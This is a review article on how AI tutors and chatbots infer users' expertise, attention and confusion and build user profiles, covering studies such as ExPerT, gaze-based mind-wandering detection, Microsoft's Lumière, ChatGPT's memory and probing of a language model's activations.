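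It is also less clear what the resulting number means. In one dialogue from the study, a tutor asked a student to find the point that divides a line in the ratio three to one. The student correctly worked out the line's length but, when asked how to use it, suggested dividing it by three, although the ratio splits the line into four equal parts. The model predicted both outcomes, but its estimate for the skill of dividing a line in a given ratio dropped from 0.62 to 0.35 just after the correct answer. Scarlatos and colleagues think the estimate dropped because the second question was harder. The lower estimate made for a good prediction but a poor record of the student's knowledge, which had not changed. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) tries to solve this by estimating the student's ability and the question's difficulty separately.

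The assistant's own messages also make it harder to infer what a user knows. A user who correctly explains a concept may understand it or may be repeating what the assistant wrote two messages earlier. *KnowSim* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated users who learn, therefore has its language-model judge read the earlier conversation.

In all these cases a student is trying to answer something, but most chatbot users only ask questions. A question is weak evidence of what someone knows, because experts and beginners can ask the same one, and anybody can copy jargon from a web page. *Clarify User Expertise* tested how consistently GPT-4o judged a person's level from a single question, using five runs on the same questions. It measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 100 when the runs always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Simple prompts scored 41 on one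 set of questions and 31 on another. Some methods were more consistent, but two of these were so mainly because they answered "unknown" about 90% of the time. That was arguably the right answer, since the questions came from exams and not from users.

More conversation helps a system judge what a person knows, but only to a degree. In *RecQuest* (2025), the best method for judging people's knowledge of a subject from their conversations with a recommender system was right 52% of the time, and single messages rarely contained explicit cues. Few builders of tutoring chatbots seem to attempt such judgments. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of these tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that only 20 kept an explicit estimate of the learner, of which 14 used it to choose what to do next.

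### ExPerT: the question and the typing

ExPerT, the chatbot that makes a new estimate of expertise for each question, uses typing rhythm as well as the words. Park and colleagues' 40 participants spent 25 minutes on each of three research tasks. The software summarized the keystrokes for each word as twelve numbers. GPT-4.1 then estimated the person's expertise from the question, these numbers and ten other questions from the same person, each with the person's self-rating.

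Its average error across the 1,270 questions was 0.398 points on the five-point expertise scale. The other methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.60 |
| Three other earlier methods | 1.25 to 1.35 |
| Best earlier method | 1.16 |
| Always guess "novice" | 0.95 |
| Typing only, with ten rated examples | 0.79 |
| Text only, with ten rated examples | 0.49 |
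| Text and typing, with ten rated examples | 0.40 |

I calculated the "always guess novice" row from Park and colleagues' counts of 651 questions at novice level, 245 at beginner, 209 at intermediate, 120 at proficient and 45 at expert. Their own comparison does not include it. All four earlier methods did worse than always guessing novice. One of them put most people at the intermediate level, which suggests that its errors came as much from misjudging the scale as from misjudging the people. The 66% reduction in error that the paper reports is relative to a very poor baseline.

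ExPerT clearly beats the constant guess, but most of its advantage probably comes from the ten rated examples. Moving from the best earlier method to text with examples cut the error by 0.67 points, and adding the typing data cut it by another 0.09. Typing may not account for all of that 0.09, because the two versions also had different instructions. In the full version, GPT-4.1 was instructed to start from the person's usual level and normally move by no more than one step. It could use typing to lower an estimate, but not to raise one on that basis alone. In the text-only version, it was instructed only to compare the new question with the examples.

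This changes how one of the paper's examples can be read. When the computer science expert asked for "everything" about two scheduling methods, the text-only version guessed novice and the full version guessed expert. GPT-4.1's explanation mentioned fluent typing, but it also cited a similar earlier question that the same person had rated at expert level.

Comparing the system with a program that ignores the question and repeats the person's most common rating from the ten examples would settle this, but Park and colleagues don't report that comparison. Each participant asked roughly 32 questions on three topics, so the ten examples would usually include several from the same task, with similar ratings. The system did worse when the examples came from other people, as they would for any new user.

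ExPerT was also unevenly accurate, with per-level F1 scores of 0.86 for novices, 0.54 for beginners and 0.43 for experts. The score for experts is very uncertain, since it is based on only 45 questions, but it matters because experts are the people a simplified explanation is most likely to hold back.

Participants in the laboratory could not copy and paste, so the software always had keystrokes to analyse. Outside the laboratory, a pasted or dictated question has no typing rhythm, and text is most misleading about expertise when it contains pasted jargon. Participants could still borrow jargon by retyping it. One business novice typed a question about the "elimination of investments in subsidiaries against equity", almost word for word from the task description. ExPerT correctly kept that person at novice, partly because of earlier questions and partly because of the many typing corrections.

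### Self-report as the standard of truth

ExPerT's error of 0.398 is the distance between its estimates and what participants said about themselves. Nobody tested what participants knew about each question before they asked it. Self-reports are the usual standard in this kind of research because they are easy to collect and can vary from one question to the next, and a test before every question would be too burdensome. But self-reports measure something different from the answers that knowledge tracing predicts.

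People use such scales differently, and they don't always judge their own knowledge well. A third-year chemist might answer "intermediate" by comparison with a professor, while a business student who knows less might answer "proficient" by comparison with friends. ExPerT's examples came from the same person, so the model learned how that person uses the scale, including any habit of rating themselves too high or too low. A low error therefore shows that the system can predict the user's answer, and a perfect score would require it to reproduce any mistake in that answer.

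As one check on self-reports, Park and colleagues also had participants rate their overall expertise on each task and take a nine-question quiz. Those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged over 7 out of 9 on every task, while novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8. This is decent evidence that self-reports track knowledge across groups, but little evidence that one person's rating on one question is right. The top group was also small, and participants took the quiz after spending time learning about the topics from the chatbot.

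ExPerT also needs ten self-ratings to predict the eleventh, and participants gave each rating with a single click. Predicting the ratings might be worthwhile for a person who asks hundreds of questions, but for someone who asks only a few, it would be easier to keep giving them by hand.

### Did people prefer the answers?

The paper's abstract reports that ExPerT raised satisfaction by 17.5%, from 3.71 to 4.36 on a five-point scale. That gain comes from data collection, when the chatbot wrote one answer without an expertise level and one for the level that the participant had just declared. The chatbot did not infer the level. Participants rated the two answers without knowing which was which. The result shows that people like answers written for the level they have chosen.

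A smaller follow-up tested the inference. Sixteen of the original participants returned and rated three new answers to each of their old questions, 522 answers in all. Answers written without a level averaged 3.59, answers for the inferred level 3.98 and answers for the declared level 4.01. Using the inferred level therefore gave about nine tenths of the gain from using the declared one. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, though with 16 people a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. The gain from inference was 11% rather than 17.5%, but the gain from declared levels was also smaller this time (12%). The drop therefore probably reflects the newer model that wrote the answers, or the different group of people, rather than errors in the inference.

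More than half of the follow-up ratings were for questions where people had called themselves novices, and only 25 were for experts' questions, too few to show much. In the main study, participants who rated themselves proficient or expert on a task gave the chatbot 3.2 out of 7 for whether its information suited their level. This was the lowest score of any group, although they had seen an answer written for their declared level every time. The experiments on learning also show that satisfied users have not necessarily understood more.

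### Asking a question back

A chatbot can also get better evidence by asking questions. The agent in *Clarify User Expertise* asks about what the user knows and how they reason, which is more like giving them an exercise than reading their query. It asked an average of 1.2 questions and became nearly three times as accurate at estimating expertise.

Its users were simulated, however. For each question, GPT-5 mapped the knowledge needed to understand the answer, and the developers hid parts of the map from GPT-4o mini, which played the user. They hid more for novices and less for experts. The agent therefore had to find only missing knowledge. Real people also have misconceptions, half-remembered terms and confident wrong answers, so one or two questions would probably reveal less about them.

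## How can a system infer engagement, confusion and mental effort?

A person's knowledge changes over days or weeks, but a reader can get lost, bored or tired within a single page. A system that detected this could give an example, ask a question or stop explaining. Researchers have mostly tried to detect engagement (whether someone's attention is on the task), confusion, and mental effort, also called cognitive load. These states are harder to infer than knowledge because the system can't check its guesses against marked answers. If a tutor overestimates a student's grasp of fractions, the student's mistakes in the next few exercises will reveal this, but nothing the student does next proves that they were confused a minute ago.

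### The signals

| Signal | What the system records | What designers take it to show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and pauses | Time on each step, undone actions, searches through menus | Being stuck or needing help | Careful thought, curiosity, a phone call |
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest, for how long, and how they jump | Attention or its absence | Closing the eyes to concentrate, a badly placed tracker |
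| Pupil size | The width of the pupil | Mental effort | A change in the light, excitement |
| Face | Movements of the facial muscles | Confusion, boredom, frustration | Poor eyesight, habit, a friend's joke |
| Heart | Pulse, sometimes from a phone camera | Difficulty or wandering attention | Coffee, exercise, nerves |
| Brain | Voltages at the scalp, from a headband | Engagement or effort | Blinking, a clenched jaw, drowsiness |
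| Wording | The user's messages | Confusion or frustration | Haste, politeness, a wrong answer from the system |

Response time is the easiest of these signals to collect, and on average it tracks effort. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), a complex chatbot conversation raised people's average rating of their own effort from 2.00 to 2.98 and made them significantly slower. But the researchers already knew which conversations were complex, whereas a chatbot would have to infer difficulty from a slow reply, and people are slow for many other reasons.

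Pupils widen during hard mental work, but they respond much more strongly to light, so a reading taken beside a window is a poor measure of mental effort.

Researchers also have to decide what a brain signal means. In *Prism* (2026), 20 people talked to four chatbots, and the researchers treated shorter sessions, fewer words and weaker brain waves as signs of lower effort. But a short session can also mean that the user gave up. The researchers measured brain waves across all frequencies together, and one of the strongest rhythms, alpha, usually grows when people relax, so weaker waves could also be a sign of more effort. Participants' own ratings agreed with the other measures, which makes the overall result easier to believe.

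There is less evidence for cameras, and EU law largely bans their use to infer emotions in schools and workplaces. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) compared language-model tutors with and without information about the student's facial expression. Human raters found no consistent difference in teaching quality.

### One detector, from labels to predictions

In *Automated Gaze-Based Mind Wandering Detection during Computerized Learning in Classrooms*, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues (2019) tried to detect when students' thoughts drifted from a lesson. They gave 135 high-school students two sessions with GuruTutor, a program that teaches biology through conversation. Each laptop had a $99 eye tracker.

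The students supplied the labels. Every 90 to 120 seconds the software beeped and asked whether they were zoning out, and they answered by pressing a key. The researchers discarded 386 of the 2,720 answers because the tracker had recorded too little data. Students had said yes in 23% of the remaining 2,334.

For each answer, the software converted the preceding 30 seconds of eye movements into 57 numbers, such as how many times the eyes came to rest and how fast they jumped between points. Students whose minds were wandering looked at fewer points and spent longer on each. The differences were modest, at most 0.41 standard deviations.

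Hutt and colleagues then trained a Bayesian network, a model that combines many uncertain clues into one probability, to predict the answers from these numbers. They used two thirds of the students for training and the other third for testing, and repeated this 15 times with different splits. No student was in both groups of the same split, so all the scores are for new people. Scores on the training students would make the model look better than it is, because a model can learn the habits of the people it was trained on.

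The detector's F1 score was 0.59, compared with 0.24 for random guessing that labeled 23% of moments as wandering. F1 combines the share of wandering moments that the detector caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The detector caught 65% of wandering moments but also raised false alarms at 52% of attentive ones.

These error rates imply a much weaker detector than the F1 score does. Out of 100 moments, students' minds wander in 23. The detector would raise an alarm at 15 of those and at 40 of the 77 attentive moments, so only about 27% of its alarms would be right. The paper reports 55%, which would fit these error rates only if students' minds wandered about half the time. At 27%, the F1 score is about 0.38, compared with 0.37 for a program that raised an alarm at every moment. An alarm therefore raises the probability that a student's mind is wandering from 23% to 27%,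 and no alarm lowers it to 18%.

Hutt and colleagues also ran the detector live with 39 other students. It scored 0.40, and chance was again 0.24. They attribute the drop from 0.59 to how the live version handled missing data, but the earlier error rates already imply a score close to 0.40.

When the researchers tested the classroom detector on 153 undergraduates in a laboratory, its score fell to 0.33. A detector trained in the laboratory scored 0.44 there and 0.43 in the classroom. The two groups differed in age and used different eye trackers, so it is hard to say what caused the gap.

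These results assume that the students' reports are accurate. People do not always notice that their minds have wandered, and some students reported it at every beep while others never did. As a check, Hutt and colleagues compared the reports with scores on a test after the lesson. Students who reported more wandering scored slightly lower (a correlation of −0.19), and the predictions of one version of the detector had a similar correlation with scores (−0.18), but neither correlation was statistically significant.

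### Who can say that a learner is confused?

Researchers who don't ask learners about their state usually rely on observers, who may disagree. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), two research assistants labelled 80 sessions of students using an AI system. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.70 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for this kind of work, but it took long discussions to reach, particularly about how to tell genuine confusion from a frustrated demand for the answer. The agreement shows that the two assistants learned to apply the same rule, but the rule may still not identify the students who are confused.

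A rule can also lump different problems together. In the scheme that *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) uses to sort students' difficulties in online maths tutoring, the category "uncertainty" covers "I don't know", "Um" and reports of technical problems. That may be fine for sorting thousands of transcripts, but a system that used it to tailor explanations might respond to a broken microphone by explaining the maths again.

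Language models can now label conversations far faster than people. Zhang and Alghowinem (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues*, had versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude each label the emotions in students' conversations with an AI tutor, then pooled the results. Confusion and curiosity were common, and frustration was less so. Pooling removes occasional errors by one model but not errors that all three share, and models trained on much the same text probably share a fair number of errors.

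Students can check the labels. In *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), students reviewed labels that a language model had given to their classroom talk, and their disagreements went beyond isolated errors. One student, Ximena, regarded expressing frustration as part of working on the maths task. Students also said they were more comfortable with this teacher than with others, which made them more willing to chat about other things. A transcript therefore doesn't show whether a remark is a sign of boredom or of ease, since this might vary between classrooms.

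Frustration with a chatbot is particularly easy to misread as confusion. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that irritated messages, such as "thats still wrong", were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop engaging. Many of these students thought ChatGPT had made a mistake, and one cited a friend's grade as evidence. A system that mistook their frustration for confusion about the subject might reply with a simpler version of the same wrong answer.

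### What happens when a system acts on the guess

Researchers at the University of British Columbia who studied explanations of a tutor's hints also wanted to know whether those explanations should change when a student is confused. *Personalizing explanations of AI hints based on user characteristics* (Bahel, 2024) describes an exploratory study of whether students using the same tutor turn to the explanations when a hint confuses them. No participant reported being confused by a hint, so the study could not answer the question. The hints may have been clear, or students may not have wanted to admit confusion. A future experiment would probably have to make some hints confusing on purpose.

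Language models often respond badly to confusion even when it is obvious, so better detection would not fix the problem. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models tend to answer confused students with vague comments or a change of topic. In one collection of tutoring conversations, teachers resolved the confusion about 89% of the time, mostly by asking guiding questions. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 923 dialogues based on published case studies of students who were distressed, disengaged or struggling, and found that the models gave only limited support suited to the case.

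A few experiments have measured learning. The best designed, reported in *Eye-Mind reader* (Mills, Gregg and colleagues, 2020), tested a program that tracked people's eyes while they read a long text about soap bubbles. When the program judged that a reader's mind was wandering, it asked them to explain the concept in their own words and, if the explanation was poor, to reread part of the text. Each reader was paired with someone in a control group who got the same interruptions, whether or not their own mind was wandering.

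The two groups did equally well on a test straight afterwards. A week later, the readers whose interruptions had followed their own attention did better on factual questions (d = 0.352) and inference questions (d = 0.307). These effects are a little smaller than those of matching support to prior knowledge. Since both groups had the same interruptions, the gain seems to come from the timing, which depended on detecting each reader's attention.

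In *Breaking out of the Lab* (Hutt, Krasich and colleagues, 2021), GuruTutor responded when it detected that a student's mind was wandering. It repeated its last point or asked a question about it, sometimes using the student's name. The researchers call this design "fail-soft" because a mistaken response should do little harm. They randomly assigned 184 students to three groups, which received these responses based on the detector's output, at times unrelated to their attention, or not at all.

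The groups did equally well on the immediate test. On a test three weeks later, students who knew little at the start remembered more, but only if they had received exactly one response. That result is fragile because the researchers defined the "exactly one" group after the fact and excluded the 155 sessions in which the detector had triggered nothing. Students who triggered the detector once may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the tutor. In an earlier trial, the detector's average estimate of mind wandering fell from 0.60 just before a response to 0.10 just after it. Some of that fall would have happened without a response, because the system tended to respond when the estimate was unusually high.

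Other systems have responded in different ways:

- GazeTutor, an earlier project, told students to pay attention when their eyes left the screen for five seconds. They did better than a control group on questions that needed deep reasoning, but the rule would also have caught anyone who closed their eyes to listen.
- AttentiveReview estimated from the pulse, measured with a phone camera, which lecture a learner had found hardest, and chose that one for review. In a test with 32 people, learners gained about as much as those who reviewed everything, in a third of the time. With so few people, the study could have missed a real difference.
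- AutoTutor told confused learners that the material could be confusing and that they should keep going, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. In an experiment, a version that responded to emotions helped students with little prior knowledge to learn more than a version that ignored them.

Unlike these systems, *NeuroChat* (Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) adapts its explanations to the learner's state. Learners wear a headband that measures brain activity, and a language model receives an engagement score with every question so that it can adjust the complexity, tone and style of its answer. In a study of 24 people, engagement was higher with NeuroChat than with an ordinary chatbot, both on the headband's measure and in their own ratings, but short-term learning did not differ significantly. The headband result is partly circular, because the chatbot was responding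 to the same score that improved.

In *MathBuddy*, Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025) present a maths tutor that picks a teaching strategy to suit the student's emotions. They report a 23-point gain in how often its replies won comparisons with others, but this measures the quality of the replies, not what students learned.

So far, the gains in learning have come from getting people to review material at the right moment. Few experiments have tested whether rewriting an explanation to match a detected state improves learning, and there is little evidence that it does.

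### Lumière and the Office Assistant

If the signals are this weak, a system will often interrupt people who don't need help. Microsoft researchers worked on this problem in the 1990s, and their project led to a well-known failure in software design.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that monitored people using Excel and estimated what help they needed and whether they wanted it at that moment. The researchers first tested whether human experts could do this. The experts sat in another room, watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system.

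The experts could often work out what a user needed, but they were usually uncertain. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice, they gave less advice and made it conditional, with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

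These sessions suggested which behaviour to look for, including searching through several menus, pausing suddenly, and immediately undoing an action. The researchers built these into a Bayesian network that allowed for other causes. In the model, needing help makes a pause more likely, but so does an unrelated distraction. A pause after a long search through the menus is therefore better evidence that the user needs help than a pause alone. The software could also adjust its time scale to each person's working speed, so that it did not treat slow workers as permanently stuck.

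The prototype offered help without being asked only when the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold. Users could set this threshold with a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The help appeared in a small window that did not interrupt typing and, if ignored, closed after a short apology. The prototype also kept a lasting record of the tasks each person had completed and the help topics they had read, and used it to adjust its estimates.

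Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character best known as the paperclip Clippy, in Office 97. It kept the Bayesian method for working out what help a user wanted and extended it to thousands of possible goals in each program, but used it only when the user asked for help. Microsoft dropped the record of each user's competence, most of the reasoning about sequences of actions, and the combination of a user's words with their recent actions. It also dropped the estimate of whether the user wanted to be interrupted, along with the threshold.

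The assistant still interrupted people. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*, a later account of the research, that the Office team used fairly simple rules to make the character appear with tips, and that the researchers had worried this would distract users. Many users did find the character intrusive, and in 2001 Microsoft stopped showing it by default.

It is unclear whether the research version would have succeeded, because Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for how often its guesses were right, and their own experts had found the task difficult. The slider might have helped most, because it let people who found the guesses useless see fewer of them.

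## How does a chatbot build a profile from conversations?

A language model can draw conclusions about a user from anything they write, whereas Microsoft's Lumière prototype could interpret only the kinds of behaviour its designers had built in, such as undoing an action. A chatbot can save these conclusions as text and consult them in later conversations, as ChatGPT does with its memory. Even with memory switched off, it can adapt to the user, because the activations the model computes while reading a conversation contain information about the person who wrote it.

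### From a sick-leave email to a guess about pressure

Eric Horvitz, one of the Lumière researchers, later helped design a far more general system that turns anything on a person's screen, such as emails or web pages, into written statements about that person (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, 2025). Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, adapted the design to read exported ChatGPT conversations. In their example, a woman who has woken up with a fever again asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She says she can still send a client handoff that night.

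A small language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, turns the user's messages into observations, which are short records of what she said: she wants a sick-leave note edited, the fever is back, and she can send the handoff tonight. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, then reads these observations along with related ones from earlier conversations and writes inferences, such as "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", with a confidence of 78%. The software links each inference to the observations and messages behind it.

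She didn't mention pressure. The model infers it from general knowledge about people who promise work while they are ill, but the same facts fit other explanations. She may have finished the handoff the day before and just want it off her mind. In another of Monteiro and colleagues' examples, the observation that someone works as a software engineer at Google leads to the inference that they probably earn $180,000 to $250,000. Users can check an observation against their own messages, but an inference is harder to check because it rests partly on the model's general knowledge about other people.

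In Shaikh and colleagues' design, a confidence score like the 78% comes from prompting the language model to rate its own statement from 1 to 10. They preferred this rating to the probabilities that the model computes internally, which tend to be overconfident. The score isn't a frequency, because nobody has counted how many people who offer to work with a fever feel under pressure.

The software revises its statements as new evidence arrives. It searches for existing statements that share words with the new one, favouring recent statements, and the model identifies which are related and rewrites them. For example, the software gave a confidence of 6 out of 10 to a statement that the paper's first author periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and the same rating to a statement recording a message about recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merged the two into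 a broader statement, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", and rated it 10. If the woman with the fever apologised for some late work a month later, the software could strengthen its guess about pressure in the same way. Contradictory evidence lowers the score. A statement that falls to zero stays on file, but ordinary searches no longer return it.

Feeling under pressure is a state, so the statement ought to fade. The design handles this with a decay score, which the model also chooses. When the software searches for related statements, it multiplies each one's relevance by a factor that shrinks with age:

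factor = exp(−2 × decay score × age in days)

With a decay score of 0.1, the factor is 0.82 after a day and 0.25 after a week. With a score of 0.6, it is 0.30 after a day and close to zero after a week. Shaikh and colleagues are inconsistent about which way the scale runs. They give a score of 1.0 to "is a Ph.D. student", a lasting fact, and 0.6 to debugging a memory leak, a temporary task. With those scores, the formula would make the factor for the doctorate fall faster than the factor for the bug.

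Shaikh and colleagues tested the design by having 18 people feed it their last 200 emails and judge the statements it produced. About 76% were accurate, compared with 74% for a stripped-down version that never searched or revised its earlier statements. Searching and revising mainly improved the confidence scores, which the researchers evaluated with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if not). Lower is better. The full design scored 0.17, and a version that revised without searching scored 0.36.

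Even 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 the system would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.76. This is partly because the system was too cautious, and many statements it rated low were true. Every statement it rated 10 out of 10 was accurate. Its confidence ratings may therefore be useful for ranking statements even though they are poor as percentages, which suggests reading "78%" as "more likely than most of the others".

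### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT was the first major chatbot with a memory, which OpenAI has since rebuilt twice. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the June 2026 version, the company introduced saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT added facts to a list during a conversation when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Facts not on the list did not carry over to later conversations, and entries stayed on it after they had stopped being true.

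In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reviews past chats and selects what to keep. At first it only supplemented the list of saved memories. The 2026 version, Dreaming V3, combines many conversations into one set of memories and updates them over time. It went first to paying subscribers in the United States, with free users due to follow within weeks. Users could read each entry in the saved list, whereas dreaming shows them a summary that they can correct.

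Dreaming can change a memory when the user has said nothing new. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This prevents ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who has gone home, as it used to. But the update also records a plan as a fact. If the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, ChatGPT could store a false memory that none of their messages support.

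OpenAI evaluated three generations of the system: saved memories alone, saved memories with the first version of dreaming, and Dreaming V3. It used three kinds of test:

- Recall: the answer has to use a fact from an earlier chat, such as which camera the user owns.
- Preferences: the answer has to respect something the user said before, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian.
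- Time: the right answer depends on what has changed since the user mentioned something.

According to OpenAI, Dreaming V3 improved on all three, with a substantial gain on the tests involving time. These tests measure whether ChatGPT uses what it knows at the right moment, not whether it draws true conclusions from hints (the difficult step in the sick-leave example) or whether a reader understands a personalised answer better than a generic one.

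In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT explains that a flash can be connected by optical fibre or electrical cable, and that the camera, housing and flash must all be compatible. With memory of the user's equipment, it recommends one particular trigger. OpenAI regards the second answer as better because it spares the user the compatibility checks. That is probably true for someone who wants to buy the part today, but the answer leaves out the general compatibility rule, which the user would need if they later changed their camera.

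*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT as assistants that retain information from past conversations and recall it later. Monteiro and colleagues note that the memory pages of current chatbots generally let people read and delete what the company has stored.

### What ChatGPT saved about real users

Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European data protection law and donated it to researchers. Of the 80 people they began with, 65 had at least one memory. The memories came from 1,058 conversations, in which ChatGPT saved something after about one message in eleven.

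Of the 2,050 memories, 84 (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to save one. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked. This is in some tension with OpenAI's later description of saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember, although its help pages did say that ChatGPT might save useful details unprompted.

The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", which probably undercounts them. For example, the search would miss "Don't bring up Stan again", which OpenAI gives as an example of a preference to follow. The words are also all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But a second study suggests that language made little difference. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used a list that included Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases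 and allowed for typing errors. It found that 95% of 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan followed no request.

Some memories that ChatGPT saves without being asked only record what the user said, such as that they are a nurse. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's history and rate how well the history supported it. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. By these ratings, about 23% of memories went beyond what the user had said. Some of the ratings are too low because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

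Most of the inferences are modest. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked what Schopenhauer meant by a sentence, and ChatGPT saved that the user was exploring his concept of the subject. That user could be a philosophy student or someone who had seen the sentence on a poster, and a later answer written for a philosophy student would be too hard for someone who had only seen the poster.

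The study's best-known figure, that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, is weaker evidence than the ratings. It measures word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's full history. A long history contains most common words. It also includes earlier memories, so a new memory can score well because it resembles one ChatGPT wrote before. When each memory was compared only with the message that triggered it, the average overlap was 47%. Word overlap also can't detect a wrong conclusion, since "User likes Nirvana" shares its most important word with the request even if the user doesn't like Nirvana.

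GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the memories. This broad category covers "fear of failure" about career decisions, but also any preference or goal, so a liking for short answers would presumably count. Of the psychological memories, 73% recorded a desire, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief.

A person's existing knowledge matters most for explanations, but ChatGPT rarely saved it. Only 7% of the psychological memories concerned knowledge, or about 75 of the 2,050 memories overall. One recorded that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was and had learned that it is a project-management tool. A good tutor would note something close to this, because it is specific and records that the user has since learned the idea. But the evidence of learning is only that the user read an explanation. A tutoring program would ask the user to do an exercise before counting the idea as learned.

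ChatGPT mostly saved lasting details, in line with OpenAI's policy of preferring them. Desires and intentions far outnumbered passing feelings and perceptions. Zaman and Hoque found exceptions in health, where people asked about a current symptom and ChatGPT saved it as a continuing condition, such as a "persistent dry cough". These memories had no expiry date, so a temporary state could remain in the profile as if it were a trait.

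Both studies are about the older system. Dash and colleagues' data come from a larger collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), for which participants donated their histories between July 2025 and January 2026. Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026. The first version of dreaming was running by then, but both studies counted only the entries that ChatGPT had written to its saved list, and neither covers Dreaming V3. The share of memories created without a request is unlikely to have fallen since, because dreaming works in the background and OpenAI designed it to need fewer requests.

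An experiment by Dash and colleagues suggests what a more thorough system might collect. They trained open language models to imitate ChatGPT's memory-writing, using memories from only five users, and then applied them to all the messages instead of only the ones ChatGPT had picked. Depending on the version, the share of memories with psychological content rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%, and the share with personal or sensitive data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. These shares changed little, but there would be many more memories, most of them about things the person had mentioned once.

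### Profiles that exist only in the activations

Chen, Wu and colleagues at Harvard tried to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status directly from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023 (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024).

The researchers needed thousands of conversations from people whose characteristics were known, and no such collection existed. So they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user who had a given characteristic. For a male user, for example, they instructed the model to make sure that the conversation reflected his gender. To check the results, they had GPT-4 guess the user's group. Its guess matched the label in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. GPT-4 could not reliably judge education unless the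 user stated it, so they did not check the education labels.

The researchers then added the words "I think the education of this user is" (or the age, and so on) to the end of each conversation and recorded the activations at the last word. In each layer of this model, those activations are a list of 5,120 numbers, x. A linear probe has its own list of 5,120 weights, θ, and estimates the probability that the user belongs to a group:

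p = σ(x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x₅₁₂₀θ₅₁₂₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to get a number, z. The function σ then turns z into a probability, which is 0.5 when z is 0 and 0.95 when z is 3. Training finds the weights that best separate one group, such as college-educated users, from the rest. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of the conversations and tested on the other 20%. The best accuracies were between 0.94 and 0.98.

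θ can also be used to change the profile. Adding a positive multiple of θ to the activations increases z, which shifts the probe's estimate towards a college-educated user. This is called steering. The researchers added such a vector at ten of the model's layers, repeatedly until the answer was complete. They asked 30 questions about each characteristic, steered the model towards opposite groups and had GPT-4 judge which answer was meant for which group, where guessing would be right half the time.

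The probe that was best at reading a characteristic was not the best at changing it. Chen and colleagues trained a second set, called control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's own last message, without the added sentence. These read slightly less accurately (0.91 to 0.96) but steered better:

| Characteristic | Groups | Training and test conversations | Accuracy of reading probe | Correct pairs, steering with reading probe | Correct pairs, steering with control probe |
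|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 4,000 | 0.98 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Gender | Male, female | 2,400 | 0.94 | 24 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 4,500 | 0.96 | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 0.97 | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

A likely reason is that after the added sentence the model is about to name the user's education, while at the end of a message it is about to help with whatever the user asked. The researchers similarly suggest that the control probes steer better because they learned from a wide variety of requests.

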